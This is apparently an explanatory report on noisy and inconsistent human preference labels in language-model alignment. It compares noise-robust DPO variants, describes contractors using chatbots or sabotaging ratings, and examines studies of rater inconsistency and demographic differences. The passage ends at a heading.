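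The proof assumes that the flip rate is the same for every pair and that the developer knows it. In practice, the developer tries several values and keeps the one that works best. In a test on film reviews, the researchers trained GPT-2-large, an early OpenAI model, to continue the opening of a review in a positive tone, and flipped 40 per cent of the labels. A sentiment classifier gave the reviews a mean score of 0.99 after ordinary DPO on clean labels. With the flipped labels, the mean was 0.88 after ordinary DPO and 0.99 after robust DPO. The same correction helped when they trained a separate reward model and then used reinforcement learning, raising the score from 0.78 to 0.94. But positive tone is an easy target, and the researchers had discarded pairs with nearly equal scores, so each remaining pair had a clear winner.

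### Dr. DPO

A developer who can't estimate the flip rate might prefer Dr. DPO ("distributionally robustifying" DPO), which Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*. It gives a comparison less weight when the model assigns a low probability, p, to the recorded choice. At the default setting, the weight is proportional to p.

The toy example for Dr. DPO has two comparisons, with p at about 0.90 for a correct label and 0.37 for a flipped one. Ordinary DPO gives each a weight of 1, while Dr. DPO at its default setting gives them weights of about 1.42 and 0.58. A single parameter controls how strongly Dr. DPO reweights comparisons. At a tenth of its default value, the weights become roughly 2 and 0, so the flipped label has almost no effect.

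Dr. DPO doesn't need an estimate of the flip rate, but it uses the model's current predictions to decide which labels to give less weight. If most labels are right, the model tends to learn the right pattern, and the flipped labels stand out. If a shortcut has already made the wrong answer the more frequent choice, the attentive raters' labels look improbable, and Dr. DPO will reduce their weight. It would do the same to labels from raters who sincerely hold a minority view.

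Wu and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons and measured how often its ranking of two answers matched the human label on held-out pairs. With 20 per cent of the training labels flipped, accuracy was 61.3 per cent for DPO, 62.5 for robust DPO and 64.2 for Dr. DPO. With 40 per cent flipped, it was 55.2, 57.1 and 58.8. Dr. DPO therefore gained 2.9 and 3.6 points over DPO, in a setting that should suit it well because the flips were random.

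Their win rates show a larger difference, but are harder to trust. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. With 40 per cent of the labels flipped, Dr. DPO won 61.7 per cent of the time, against 49.0 per cent for DPO. But with no added flips, Dr. DPO won only 56.7 per cent. Flipping labels is unlikely to have improved the model, so the win rates probably vary by several points by chance.

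### The unbiased losses of 2026

*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds the noise into the model's prediction. It uses the same derivation for two losses, one for reward models (URM) and one for training the language model directly (UDPO).

It starts by distinguishing the better answer from the answer that a noisy label will name. Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.9 of being better, and the flip rate is 0.2. The label should then say A with a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.74. The training procedure compares this 0.74 with the recorded labels, instead of the 0.9. The model can therefore become certain that A is better while the formula still expects a fifth of the labels to say B. With Δ for the gap between the score of the recorded choice and that of the other answer, and a for ε/(1 − ε), the loss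 simplifies to:

loss = −ln[(e^Δ + a)/(e^Δ + 1)]

If the flip rate a is zero, the new loss is the same as the ordinary loss. If a is above zero, labels that the model strongly disagrees with have less effect on training. For example, when the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 2 per cent, the ordinary loss pushes on the score gap with almost the maximum force of 1. With a flip rate of 0.2, the new loss reduces that force to about 0.05. Its push is strongest when the model gives the recorded choice a probability of one third, so training concentrates on pairs the model is still unsure about.

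Apart from a constant that doesn't affect training, the 2026 loss is the same formula that Ray Chowdhury and colleagues wrote down two years earlier and set aside as biased. The two groups mean different things by bias. Robust DPO has the same average loss as clean data would give, while the 2026 loss has a different average but, under its assumptions, reaches its minimum at the same place as the clean-data loss.

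Wang and colleagues prove that the developer needs only an upper limit on the flip rate, provided that it is below one half. If the true rate is lower than the limit, the best solution stays the same. This is useful in practice, but it depends on their assumption that one answer in every pair is certainly better. When raters sincerely disagree, a limit set high to guard against carelessness exaggerates the majority's preference. Suppose a pool of entirely attentive raters splits 75 to 25 over the loan refusal, and the developer sets the limit at 30 per cent to be safe. The loss will treat the whole minority as flipped labels and push the model toward certainty that A is better. With the same limit, the model would learn a sincere split of 60 to 40 as 75 to 25.

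### How much the corrections gained

Wang and colleagues tested all of these methods together. They flipped 0, 20 or 40 per cent of the existing labels in Anthropic's dialogues and in Reddit summaries, then trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, on the data. GPT-5 compared the trained model's answers with those of the starting model. The table gives win rates in per cent.

| Method | Dialogue, 0% flipped | Dialogue, 20% | Dialogue, 40% | Summaries, 0% flipped | Summaries, 20% | Summaries, 40% |
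|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 |
| Robust DPO | 88.0 | 89.3 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.5 | 77.3 |
| Dr. DPO | 88.2 | 88.2 | 81.6 | 86.8 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| UDPO | 90.8 | 90.4 | 85.6 | 86.3 | 85.3 | 77.2 |

With 20 per cent of the preference labels flipped, the corrected methods beat DPO by 8 to 10 points in dialogue and 19 to 21 in summaries. With 40 per cent flipped, they beat it by 12 to 16 points and 21 to 27. The corrected methods differed much less from one another, and Dr. DPO beat the newer method by almost six points on the most heavily corrupted summaries. The gains were also smaller for separate reward models. When the reward model picked the best of 20 answers and 40 per cent of the labels were flipped, URM raised the win rate from 69.7 to 72.6 in dialogue and from 69.1 to 77.5 in summaries.

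UDPO leads DPO by 14 points on summaries before anyone flips a label, so much of its advantage there has nothing to do with the added flips. Wang and colleagues attribute this lead to errors already in the human data. Those errors may explain part of it, but crediting them with all of it would require ruling out other explanations. Ordinary DPO may also fit its training data too closely, in which case any loss that fits the data less closely would help. IPO, a variant of DPO that uses a squared error and doesn't correct for flipped labels, scored 86.5 on the same unaltered summaries, slightly more than UDPO.

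### Flipped labels and careless people

In all these experiments, a program flipped labels at random across the whole dataset. Human raters may instead favor longer answers or make more mistakes when they are tired at the end of a shift. They contradict themselves too, but the rate at which they do so doesn't show whether their errors are equally random. The experiments therefore show that training can still work with many random errors, but not that it can work with as many errors from careless people.

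A shortcut would defeat the corrections as well. In the example with 30 per cent shortcut ratings, 58 per cent of labels favour the longer answer, although only 40 per cent of attentive raters do. The true flip rate is 18 per cent. If a developer knew this rate and entered it into robust DPO or UDPO, the model would learn a preference of (0.58 − 0.18)/(1 − 0.36), or 62.5 per cent, for the longer answer. That is further from the attentive raters' preference than the uncorrected 58 per cent, because the correction assumes that flips are equally likely in both directions. Wang and colleagues extend their theory to flip rates that differ from pair to pair, but only if wrong labels remain a minority on each pair, and in this example they are the majority.

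One study comes closer to real errors by cleaning human labels instead of corrupting them. In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 judge each pair in Anthropic's dialogue data four times. In the training set, GPT-4's judgments matched the human label on 51,714 pairs and differed from it on 20,938. The researchers kept both groups and removed about 3,600 other pairs, most of them because the four judgments were evenly split. Two models trained with DPO scored higher on a mixed test set with the cleaned data than with the original data. One scored −9.4 instead of −10.1, and the other −9.0 instead of −9.3.

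The improvement is consistent with real labelling errors harming the model, but the judge was another reward model, Starling-34B, from a project that relied on AI feedback. It may share GPT-4's preferences, in which case it would give higher scores to a model that had learned them. A disagreement with GPT-4 also doesn't show that a rater was careless. Anthropic had let its raters decide what made a response better, so some of the 20,938 labels may record what an attentive person preferred.

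## What disengaged and uncertain raters do

When raters lose interest in their work, some rush, some choose at random, some deliberately pick the worse answer, and some hand the task to a chatbot. Other raters pay attention but have no settled opinion about what they are judging, so their scores can vary as much as those of someone who isn't reading. A developer who sees only the recorded choices may struggle to tell these kinds of raters apart, although they affect the data differently and need different remedies.

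### What contractors have told reporters

On 22 September 2026, Cox reported that contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI. One contractor told him that colleagues used it "all the time" and that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught. Another admitted to using it and shared what they presented as a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

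Two of the contractors worked for Mercor. The company told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used them. It did not say how many people it had removed.

In these accounts, speeding is mainly a clue for contractors who review their colleagues' work. They also look for repetitive wording and AI-style punctuation. Their instructions forbid detection software as unreliable and require them to "judge the overall pattern, not one clue". That caution makes sense because a rater may finish quickly by being skilled at the job, clicking without reading, or pasting the task into a chatbot.

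A fourth contractor, who has worked for various AI companies, sometimes chose answers at random and also described choosing the worst one on purpose to sabotage the training. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* quotes the contractor doubting that this made much difference, since hundreds of others rate answers too.

A rater who deliberately reverses every choice does twice the damage of one who chooses at random, because the reversed choices cancel out an attentive rater's. A saboteur has to read the answers to find the worst one, so they could pass an attention check and still make the same wrong choice every time.

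New Scientist interviewed people who train AI models in 2026, and they described similar conduct, according to HuffPost Greece. A worker under the pseudonym Alice said that every company she had worked for had clear rules against using AI, but she doubted that they could stop it. She tells her chatbot to avoid the usual signs of AI writing. "Bob" broke the rules himself before his employer promoted him to catch others. He searched screenshots taken at random moments and found ChatGPT open in other tabs. "Carol" feared losing her income, so she began by asking a chatbot to check her work against the guidelines. She later put everything through one.

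All of these accounts are anonymous, and none gives a rate. "Tons" of people in a group of thousands could mean one in a hundred or one in five. Counting dismissals wouldn't give a reliable rate either, because it would miss people who hide their AI use well. The causes are also uncertain. Alice blames poverty wages and short contracts, but Tom's Hardware reports that a Project Lily reviewer, reportedly paid over $50 an hour, found the work "very rote", so better pay may not relieve boredom.

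### How many crowd workers use AI

The best-known measurement of how many crowd workers use AI to do their tasks dates from 2023. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, researchers at the Swiss university EPFL, hired 44 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise extracts from medical research papers. They analysed the summaries with a model they had trained themselves and estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of the workers had used a language model (Fanatical Futurist, *The people tasked with training AI are outsourcing their work to AI*, 2023).

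That range may not apply to raters in 2026. Chatbots are better and more familiar now, which could push the rate up. But the workers in the study had to write a summary, which a chatbot can do in seconds. Raters choosing between two answers only have to click one, so those who want to avoid comparing them can guess faster than they can paste both into a chatbot. AI saves more time on projects such as Lily, which also ask for a summary of the user's request and a written critique. Even there, a rater might let a chatbot write the critique and still choose the score herself.

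*The Secret Life of Data Labelers* gives no rate either, but describes labellers sharing tricks in private WhatsApp groups. Besides using AI models, they disguise their locations with proxy servers and keep several accounts in case a company suspends one. These tricks can make a pool of raters look more diverse than it is. If one person in Nairobi rates through three accounts that appear to be in different countries, the developer may count three independent opinions.

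Reports on this subject often warn of model collapse, the decline in quality that can follow when developers train models on AI-generated material. Mark Lee of the University of Birmingham told New Scientist that full collapse is probably not happening, because even 10 per cent human data would prevent it. But with that little human data in the ratings, and a chatbot supplying the other 90 per cent of the comparisons, the reward model would mostly learn the chatbot's preferences, whether or not the quality of later text declined. Raters who used the same chatbot would also tend to agree with one another, so a developer who selected raters for agreement might keep them.

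### Raters with no settled opinion

Even a conscientious rater may have no opinion to report. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that people's answers to the same questions on several political issues correlated little over time. He concluded that many of them held no stable view. An answer from someone who has no opinion on the question is called a non-attitude. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and the pattern of responses changes sharply when a survey adds "I don't know" as an option.

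People can also form a preference while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. This is what psychologists call a constructed preference, and it can depend on wording. People choose differently when they read about a 90 per cent survival rate than when they read about a 10 per cent death rate. It can also depend on the form of the question. Lichtenstein and Slovic showed in 1971 that people may choose A over B but give B the higher value on a numerical scale. A developer could therefore get different preferences from the same raters by asking for scores instead of comparisons.

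Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply this research to RLHF. They propose four types of response:

- A non-attitude carries no information about the rater's values, so a developer should exclude it or give it less weight.
- A constructed preference carries some information, but the developer should interpret it cautiously and ask better questions.
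- A measurement artefact comes from a fault in the rating process, such as a rater misunderstanding the scale. The remedy is to fix the task or screen the raters.
- A genuine preference reflects what the rater values, even if it isn't fully settled, and belongs in the training data.

The boundaries between these types are blurry. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if someone picks A in 75 per cent of contexts, a model can reasonably learn a weak preference for A. They also point out that a consistent rater may be answering a different question from the one intended. For example, one person may always take "helpful" to mean informative while another always takes it to mean comforting, and repeating the question wouldn't reveal the difference.

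### Inconsistent scores in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues analysed two existing datasets to see how often raters contradict themselves. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people to talk with language models and score the answers. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to score the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0, for a question about the weather in Seattle, to 100, for a question about child trafficking. These raters saw no answers to the prompts, so their scores are only indirect evidence about how people rate a model's replies.

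Ghafouri and colleagues used a small language model to convert each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They compared these lists using a similarity measure that equals 1 when two lists point in the same direction. They paired prompts with a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM, which contains repeated prompts, and at least 0.7 in PluriHarms, which doesn't. A pair counted as inconsistent if the same rater's two scores differed by at least 15 points.

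| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs scored by the same rater | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median rater's own rate of inconsistency | 56.4% | 36.7% |

These rates overstate how often raters contradicted themselves. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical answers. In the other 71, a rater may have liked one answer more than another, which is what they were supposed to judge. The paper doesn't report how many of the consistent pairs had identical answers, so a corrected rate can't be calculated from its figures.

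The PRISM rate also varies within the paper. It is 54.9 per cent in a robustness check that uses the same similarity threshold but 43,933 pairs instead of 683. The paper doesn't explain why there are so many more pairs, but the check may have matched prompts without matching answers. PRISM raters scored up to four models' answers to their opening prompt, so this would produce many pairs of good and bad answers. A high rate of "inconsistency" would then mostly show that raters could tell good answers from bad ones.

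The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. Its 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. One researcher judged three of the pairs equivalent and expected raters to find one prompt more harmful in each of the other four. For instance, one prompt asks how a particular school records and shares students' grades, while its partner asks what personal details the school keeps. Their average harm scores were 28 and 51, a sensible difference. About 106 of the 240 inconsistent ratings differed in the direction the researcher expected. Excluding them leaves at most 134, or 20 per cent of the observations.

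The three equivalent pairs are better evidence, and 16.7 per cent of the paired scores on them differed by more than 30 points. The share was 5 per cent for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, 22 per cent for two questions about reverse-engineering an app, and 24 per cent for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls. One rater scored one reactor request 100 and the other 0.

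Ghafouri and colleagues interpret these differences as constructed preferences, shaped by how alarming the wording sounds. The problem could also be competence, since a rater who knows little about reactors might not realise that the two requests amount to the same thing. Either way, the wording shifted ratings in a common direction, with one reactor request averaging 80 and the other 65. This is more like a shortcut than random answering, so adding more raters wouldn't remove it.

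The researchers also surveyed 15 people. Two of them (about 13 per cent) changed a score by at least 15 points between equivalent prompts, which is too few to conclude much about raters in general.

### The 44 repeated ratings

For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the PRISM pairs in which the prompt, answer and model were the same. They sorted the remaining 44 cases, which had an average difference of 35 points, into their four types.

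| Type of response | Cases | Average difference | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 36.5 | A standard reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 33.1 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | 31.0 | An answer that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 22.0 | An answer agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

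Non-attitudes make up 57 per cent of the 44 cases, which the researchers selected because the scores conflicted. They didn't classify the cases with consistent scores, so this percentage can't be applied to ratings in general.

The classification is also partly circular. Ghafouri and colleagues judged whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about each exchange, and labelled a case a non-attitude largely when they thought no one could. All 18 generic exchanges, such as greetings and thanks, and seven of the eight factual ones were labelled non-attitudes, while none of the other 18 cases were. This pattern follows mostly from how the researchers defined their categories, though they treat it as support for those categories. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference could produce identical scores.

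The context may also have changed, since a cheerful reply to "thank you" might deserve a high score after good advice and a low one after bad advice. Raters may also have judged a greeting against the other answers on the screen. Matching the latest prompt and answer doesn't control for either possibility.

The ratings may have been made close together in time. Ghafouri and colleagues describe them as separate occasions, but their matching rules don't require any interval. After the opening turn, PRISM showed raters two answers from the same model. In reply to a greeting or a thank-you, these could easily have been identical, and a rater might have scored one and ignored the other. Four of the nine examples in the paper include a score of exactly 50, which is what an untouched slider would record if it started at the midpoint. This explanation is speculative, but checking whether the matched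 answers came from the same turn would test it.

Ordinary imprecision could account for some of the remaining differences. PRISM's slider ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and hid the numbers, so raters couldn't deliberately repeat an earlier score. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that this adds some noise to each person's ratings. The 15-point cut-off is roughly one standard deviation of a rater's score shifts. If those shifts followed a bell curve, about a third would exceed the cut-off without any special explanation. Selecting large differences also tends to select scores that were extreme by chance, and a second score would usually be closer to the middle.

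Raters may compare answers consistently even when their scores vary. For example, a rater who scores an answer 87 once and 54 later may prefer it to the same alternative both times.

### Whether inattention explains the inconsistency

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention can't fully explain their results. They write that inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks and do well on unambiguous items, but they present no analysis to support this. Even if the inconsistencies do persist, inattention could still contribute to them, because a rater who passes a check may lose concentration ten prompts later, especially in a task with 150 prompts.

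Their second argument is that inconsistency varies with wording and content, but inattention could also cause this variation. Raters may concentrate less on a greeting than on an answer about slavery, which could produce many inconsistent scores for greetings. A rater who skims is also probably more likely to react to one alarming phrase and miss that two requests mean the same thing.

The PluriHarms data make it unlikely that most raters clicked at random throughout. On the Goldman Sachs questions, 89 per cent of raters gave scores within 15 points of each other. People clicking at random would rarely do that, so most of these raters must have read at least some of the prompts. The evidence fits a mixture of skimming, ignorance and unsettled opinion, but it can't show how much each contributes.

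Researchers could better tell inattention from lack of opinion by repeating items after a delay, recording how long people spend on them, and offering a "can't judge" option. If most of the contradictory scores were given quickly, inattention would be the likelier cause. If people contradicted themselves after reading slowly and often chose "can't judge", many of them probably had no opinion, and asking those people to try harder wouldn't help.

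### Inconsistency and lenient harm ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that inconsistent raters judge prompts less harmful, but this result uses a different measure of inconsistency. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as child harm and privacy, and calculated how much each rater's scores varied within a theme. They then divided that variance by the average variance of random sets of the same size drawn from that rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores within a theme are no more alike than their scores for random prompts. Most raters had ratios below 1.

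The correlation between this ratio and a rater's average harm score was −0.65. Raters with ratios below the median gave scores 13.2 points higher, on average, than those above it. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgements bias the data towards permissiveness.

But a high ratio doesn't necessarily mean a rater is unstable. Prompts on one theme can differ greatly in severity, and a careful rater should score them differently. The limits of the scale can also make lenient raters appear less consistent. Suppose five prompts about weapons have severities of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and five about other subjects have severities of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. A strict rater adds 30 points to each, up to 100. A lenient rater subtracts 40, down to 0.

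The strict rater scores the weapons prompts 80, 90, 100, 100 and 100, while the lenient rater scores them 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. Both apply a fixed rule and would give the same scores tomorrow. Yet the strict rater's ratio for weapons is 0.17 and the lenient rater's is 0.74, because the strict scores bunch at the top of the scale. Such bunching could produce some of the reported correlation even if lenient raters were no less stable than strict ones.

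The researchers simulated panels of five raters and used a score of 50 as the boundary between harmful and harmless. Removing the less consistent half of raters flipped the majority harm verdict for 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3 per cent. The paper's headline figure is 18.6 per cent, which appears to combine this test with a second one that removed the more consistent half and changed 11 verdicts. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7 per cent of the prompts.

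The paper's abstract also describes the 13.2-point difference between the two halves as the effect of filtering, but removing one half would change the overall average by only about half as much.

Fewer verdicts would probably flip in an ordinary dataset, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts, on which small changes in the panel can easily reverse a verdict. They aimed to take 64 per cent of their prompts from the middle three of their eleven harm levels. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many verdicts would change if they removed a random half of the raters, so it's hard to say how much inconsistency itself contributes.

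Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether a developer could identify inconsistent raters in advance. Age, education, politics, psychological traits and other characteristics explained almost none of the variation in the ratio, so screening on these characteristics would be a poor way to find them. Filtering by the ratio itself would make the harm ratings stricter, but might do so by removing people who sincerely consider borderline requests acceptable. The researchers didn't train a reward model with and without the inconsistent raters, and they leave open whether filtering would improve one.

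## Whether raters' backgrounds predict their ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues could not use people's age, education or politics to predict how inconsistent their ratings would be. A developer who recruits for diversity is instead counting on people from different backgrounds to prefer different answers. The evidence partly supports this. Some groups rate some kinds of text differently on average, but a person's background is a poor guide to how that person will rate a particular item.

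### Separating the item, the person and the group

Suppose twenty women rate one set of answers, twenty men rate another, and the women give lower scores. The women may be stricter, or they may have seen worse answers. To find out which, researchers need many people from each group to rate the same items. Most datasets have only three to five raters per item, which is too few.

Repeated ratings create a problem of their own. One very strict woman who rates 350 answers adds 350 low scores, and a careless analysis could mistake her habits for a pattern among women. Researchers therefore use a multilevel model, which gives each item and each person a separate adjustment:

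rating = overall average + item effect + person effect + group effect + remainder

Suppose the average harm score is 40 out of 100, and a rater scores a conversation about building a weapon. The conversation might add 30 points, and her group might add 5. She is more lenient than most people in her group, which subtracts 12. A remainder of 4, which covers rating mistakes and her particular reaction to this conversation, brings her score to 67.

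Much of the apparent conflict in this literature comes from researchers answering different questions. Some test whether the group effect is reliably different from zero, while others measure how much of the variance in ratings it explains (R²).

### Safety ratings from the United States and India

In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues at Google (2023) had 96 people in the United States and India judge 990 conversations in which someone was trying to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Four months later they repeated this with 96 raters, 19 of whom had taken part the first time. In each round, about 40 people answered 24 safety questions about each conversation, which is an unusually large number of raters per item. On roughly a quarter of the conversations, the votes for "safe" and "unsafe" were nearly even.

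Based on the researchers' figures, two American raters gave different answers to about 1.1 of the 24 questions on average, and two Indian raters to about 2.3. The average was about 1.3 for two women and 2.1 for two men. Women's ratings also differed significantly from men's.

Agreement within a group is hard to interpret, though. People may agree because they share an outlook or because they seldom flag anything, and they may disagree because some of them aren't reading. The most divided subgroup, Indian men from one of the two recruitment platforms, had fewer than a dozen members, so a few erratic raters could account for its result. Eleven of the 19 people who took part twice contradicted their earlier answers at least ten times.

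Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) released two sets of such ratings in *DICES Dataset*. The first, DICES-990, covers 990 conversations and has 173 raters. The earlier study had the same number of raters if the 19 repeat raters are counted once, so the two papers almost certainly describe the same people and should not count as independent evidence.

The second set, DICES-350, is better suited to comparing groups. All 123 of its raters lived in the United States, and each judged all 350 conversations. The researchers aimed for equal numbers in each of twelve groups, which combined three age bands with four racial or ethnic categories. After they dropped 19 people for poor work, 104 remained, including 25 White, 23 Black, 22 Latine and 21 Asian raters. Even so, it was unclear which group agreed most among themselves, because Latine raters did by one measure and White raters did by two others.

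### Where the differences were largest

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, fitted multilevel models to both sets together, with 252 raters and more than 100,000 ratings. Neither race nor gender alone made a clear difference to safety ratings once they held the other characteristics constant, but combinations of the two did. South Asian women were substantially more likely than White raters of either sex to withhold a "safe" rating, while East Asian women were an estimated 53.5 per cent less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe. Grouping both as "Asian women" would have hidden much of the difference.

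These estimates rest on few people. The sample included 24 raters classed as Asian, 46 as South Asian and 10 as Indigenous, before any division by gender. The model also has no term for country, so an effect of living in India may appear as an effect of South Asian ethnicity. "Other" was the only racial category that stood out on its own. Its members were an estimated 2.6 times as likely as White raters to withhold a "safe" rating. But the seven members were four Middle Eastern or North African raters, two who preferred not to say and one who chose "Other", so it is hard to see what shared background could explain their ratings.

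Age had a stronger effect, but the paper is inconsistent about its direction. According to the text, each step up in age group went with 35 per cent fewer "safe" ratings, but according to the graph's caption, "unsafe" ratings fell with age.

In one DICES-350 conversation, a user wrote "let's look for the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Seventy per cent of Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 36 per cent of White raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that the history of racial violence against Black Americans explains the gap, which is plausible. However, they chose the example to illustrate their point, and a handful of the 350 conversations could show gaps this large by chance.

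The part of the paper's models that includes demographics accounts for 28 to 30 per cent of the variance (R²), but it also includes the phase of data collection, which was associated with the largest differences. The figure therefore doesn't measure the effect of demographics alone. South Asian raters had an estimated 63 per cent chance of calling a conversation safe in the first phase and 11 per cent in the third, when the conversations were different and all the raters lived in the United States. A model that adjusted only for each person and each conversation, without demographics, already accounted for 59 per cent of the variance.

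### What PRISM participants discussed and preferred

The Google raters all judged conversations that someone else had written, but in PRISM, Kirk and colleagues let people choose what to talk about. They recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through the research platform Prolific. Two samples of about 300 people roughly matched the census populations of Britain and the United States, and 33 smaller national studies covered other regions. Even so, the participants were disproportionately White, Western and educated. They completed a survey about themselves and what they wanted from a language model, and 1,396 of them then held 8,011 conversations with 21 models.

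Kirk and colleagues asked each participant to have two conversations about anything, two about something that mattered to them and two about something controversial. A program sorted 70 per cent of the opening prompts into 22 topics. They then tested whether gender, age, birth region, ethnicity and religion predicted which topics people chose. Eleven per cent of these relationships were statistically significant, compared with about 1 per cent expected by chance. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, older people asked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region.

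Most topics still drew a wide range of people. Among small clusters of similar prompts, 84 per cent were at least as demographically mixed as a random draw would have been. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists.

Preferences between models also varied by region. Llama-2-7b ranked seventh overall but fourteenth among participants in Asia, and Mistral-7b ranked fourteenth overall but seventh in Africa. These shifts look larger than they are, because a small change in scores can move a model several places. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the top ten models scored nearly the same. Participants in different regions also asked different questions, and rankings varied by subject, so regional preferences are harder to isolate in PRISM than in DICES-350, where everyone judged the same conversations.

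In a simulation, the researchers let small groups pick the model they had rated highest on average, then checked how the rest of the population had rated it. Larger representative groups usually chose better than smaller ones. In the American sample, a group of 100 White participants chose a model that suited the whole population slightly better than the one chosen by a representative group of 100, but it suited non-White participants worse. Changing who chose could help only to a limited extent, because people's preferences differed so widely. Even the most popular model in the American sample came first only 45 per cent of the time when participants compared it with three others.

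### How little background explains about individuals

In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) used people's background characteristics together to predict how they had labelled texts. For many tasks, these characteristics explained less than 10 per cent of the variance in the labels, which is an argument against relying on demographics.

How well people's backgrounds predict their answers depends on the question. Hu and Collier also gave language models people's backgrounds and asked them to predict survey answers. The best models explained up to 81 per cent of the variance in human responses, but the backgrounds helped little on questions where they were only weakly related to people's answers. A developer can't assume that a characteristic that predicts survey answers will also predict who finds a chatbot's reply rude.

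Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) explain the problem in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*. Social scientists have long warned against the ecological fallacy, which is the mistake of inferring something about an individual from their group's average. Women may find a comment more toxic on average, for example, but a particular woman may not. The researchers added layers for raters' demographic groups to models that predict how each rater will label toxic content, but this did not significantly improve the predictions.

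This is a demanding test of whether demographics improve predictions, because the models could already learn each rater's habits from that person's earlier labels. It shows that background adds little once a developer has those labels. Background could still help predict the ratings of someone who has not rated anything yet.

Orlikowski and colleagues returned to the question in *Beyond Demographics* (2025), which fine-tuned a Llama model on raters' labels and backgrounds. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model's predictions were better than those from the text alone, but that the improvement didn't come from the demographic information.

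Xu, Derricks and their colleagues thought a model built around demographics might do better. Their system contains many small networks and sends each text through two or three of them, depending partly on who the rater is. They tested it against several other models on five datasets.

On the largest dataset, in which 17,172 people rated comments for toxicity, the system predicted ratings more accurately than every competing model for every demographic group. It also did well at predicting ratings of offensiveness and of doctors' communication with patients. On DICES-350, where background was only weakly related to safety ratings, the fine-tuned Llama model did better. Because the system also learns a profile of each individual rater, its results don't show how well demographics alone predict ratings.

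### Asking a model to answer as a group member

A developer who lacks raters from some group might ask a language model to stand in for them. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested this with 23 openly available models. The models rated how offensive, polite or intimate a text was, with and without an instruction to answer as a member of a particular group, such as Black women. The researchers compared the models' ratings with those from real members of each group.

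The table gives some of their results, converted to a scale from 0 to 100. The last column is the average change for models that developers had trained to follow instructions.

| Judgement and group | Real difference from the average rater | Change when the model answered as that group |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black raters | +5.2 | +8.0 |
| Offensiveness, White raters | −1.8 | −2.6 |
| Offensiveness, women | +0.3 | +3.9 |
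| Politeness, Asian raters | −2.7 | +2.9 |
| Intimacy, Black raters | +4.8 | +3.0 |

The models exaggerated how offensive Black raters find the comments, produced a difference for women that real raters did not show, and shifted politeness ratings in the wrong direction for Asian raters. On offensiveness, a model told to answer as a Black rater matched real Black raters less well than the same model without that instruction. Prompting is therefore a poor substitute for recruiting people. The differences between groups of real raters are also small. The largest in the table, 5.2 points, is about a fifth of one step on the raters' five-point scale.

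Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, examined which raters models resemble least. They took cases where a model chose a label that no human had chosen, summarised its uncertainty on those cases in three numbers, and compared this profile with similar profiles of real raters. They then calculated the share of each demographic group that fell in the quarter of raters closest to the model. With profiles built from three of their four datasets, that share was lowest for men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa, at about 22 per cent, and highest for women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania, at about 29 per cent.

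The young African men were also the largest group, with 169 members. Lai and colleagues conclude that adding more raters from a group is not enough to bring a model closer to it. Their experiment can't establish that, because they did not train the models on these people's ratings. The gap is also small, at about 36 of the 169 men compared with 42 under an even split. With the fourth dataset, the only one these people had rated, results varied by model, and one Llama model resembled the young African men slightly more often than an even split would predict.

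### Why both findings can be true

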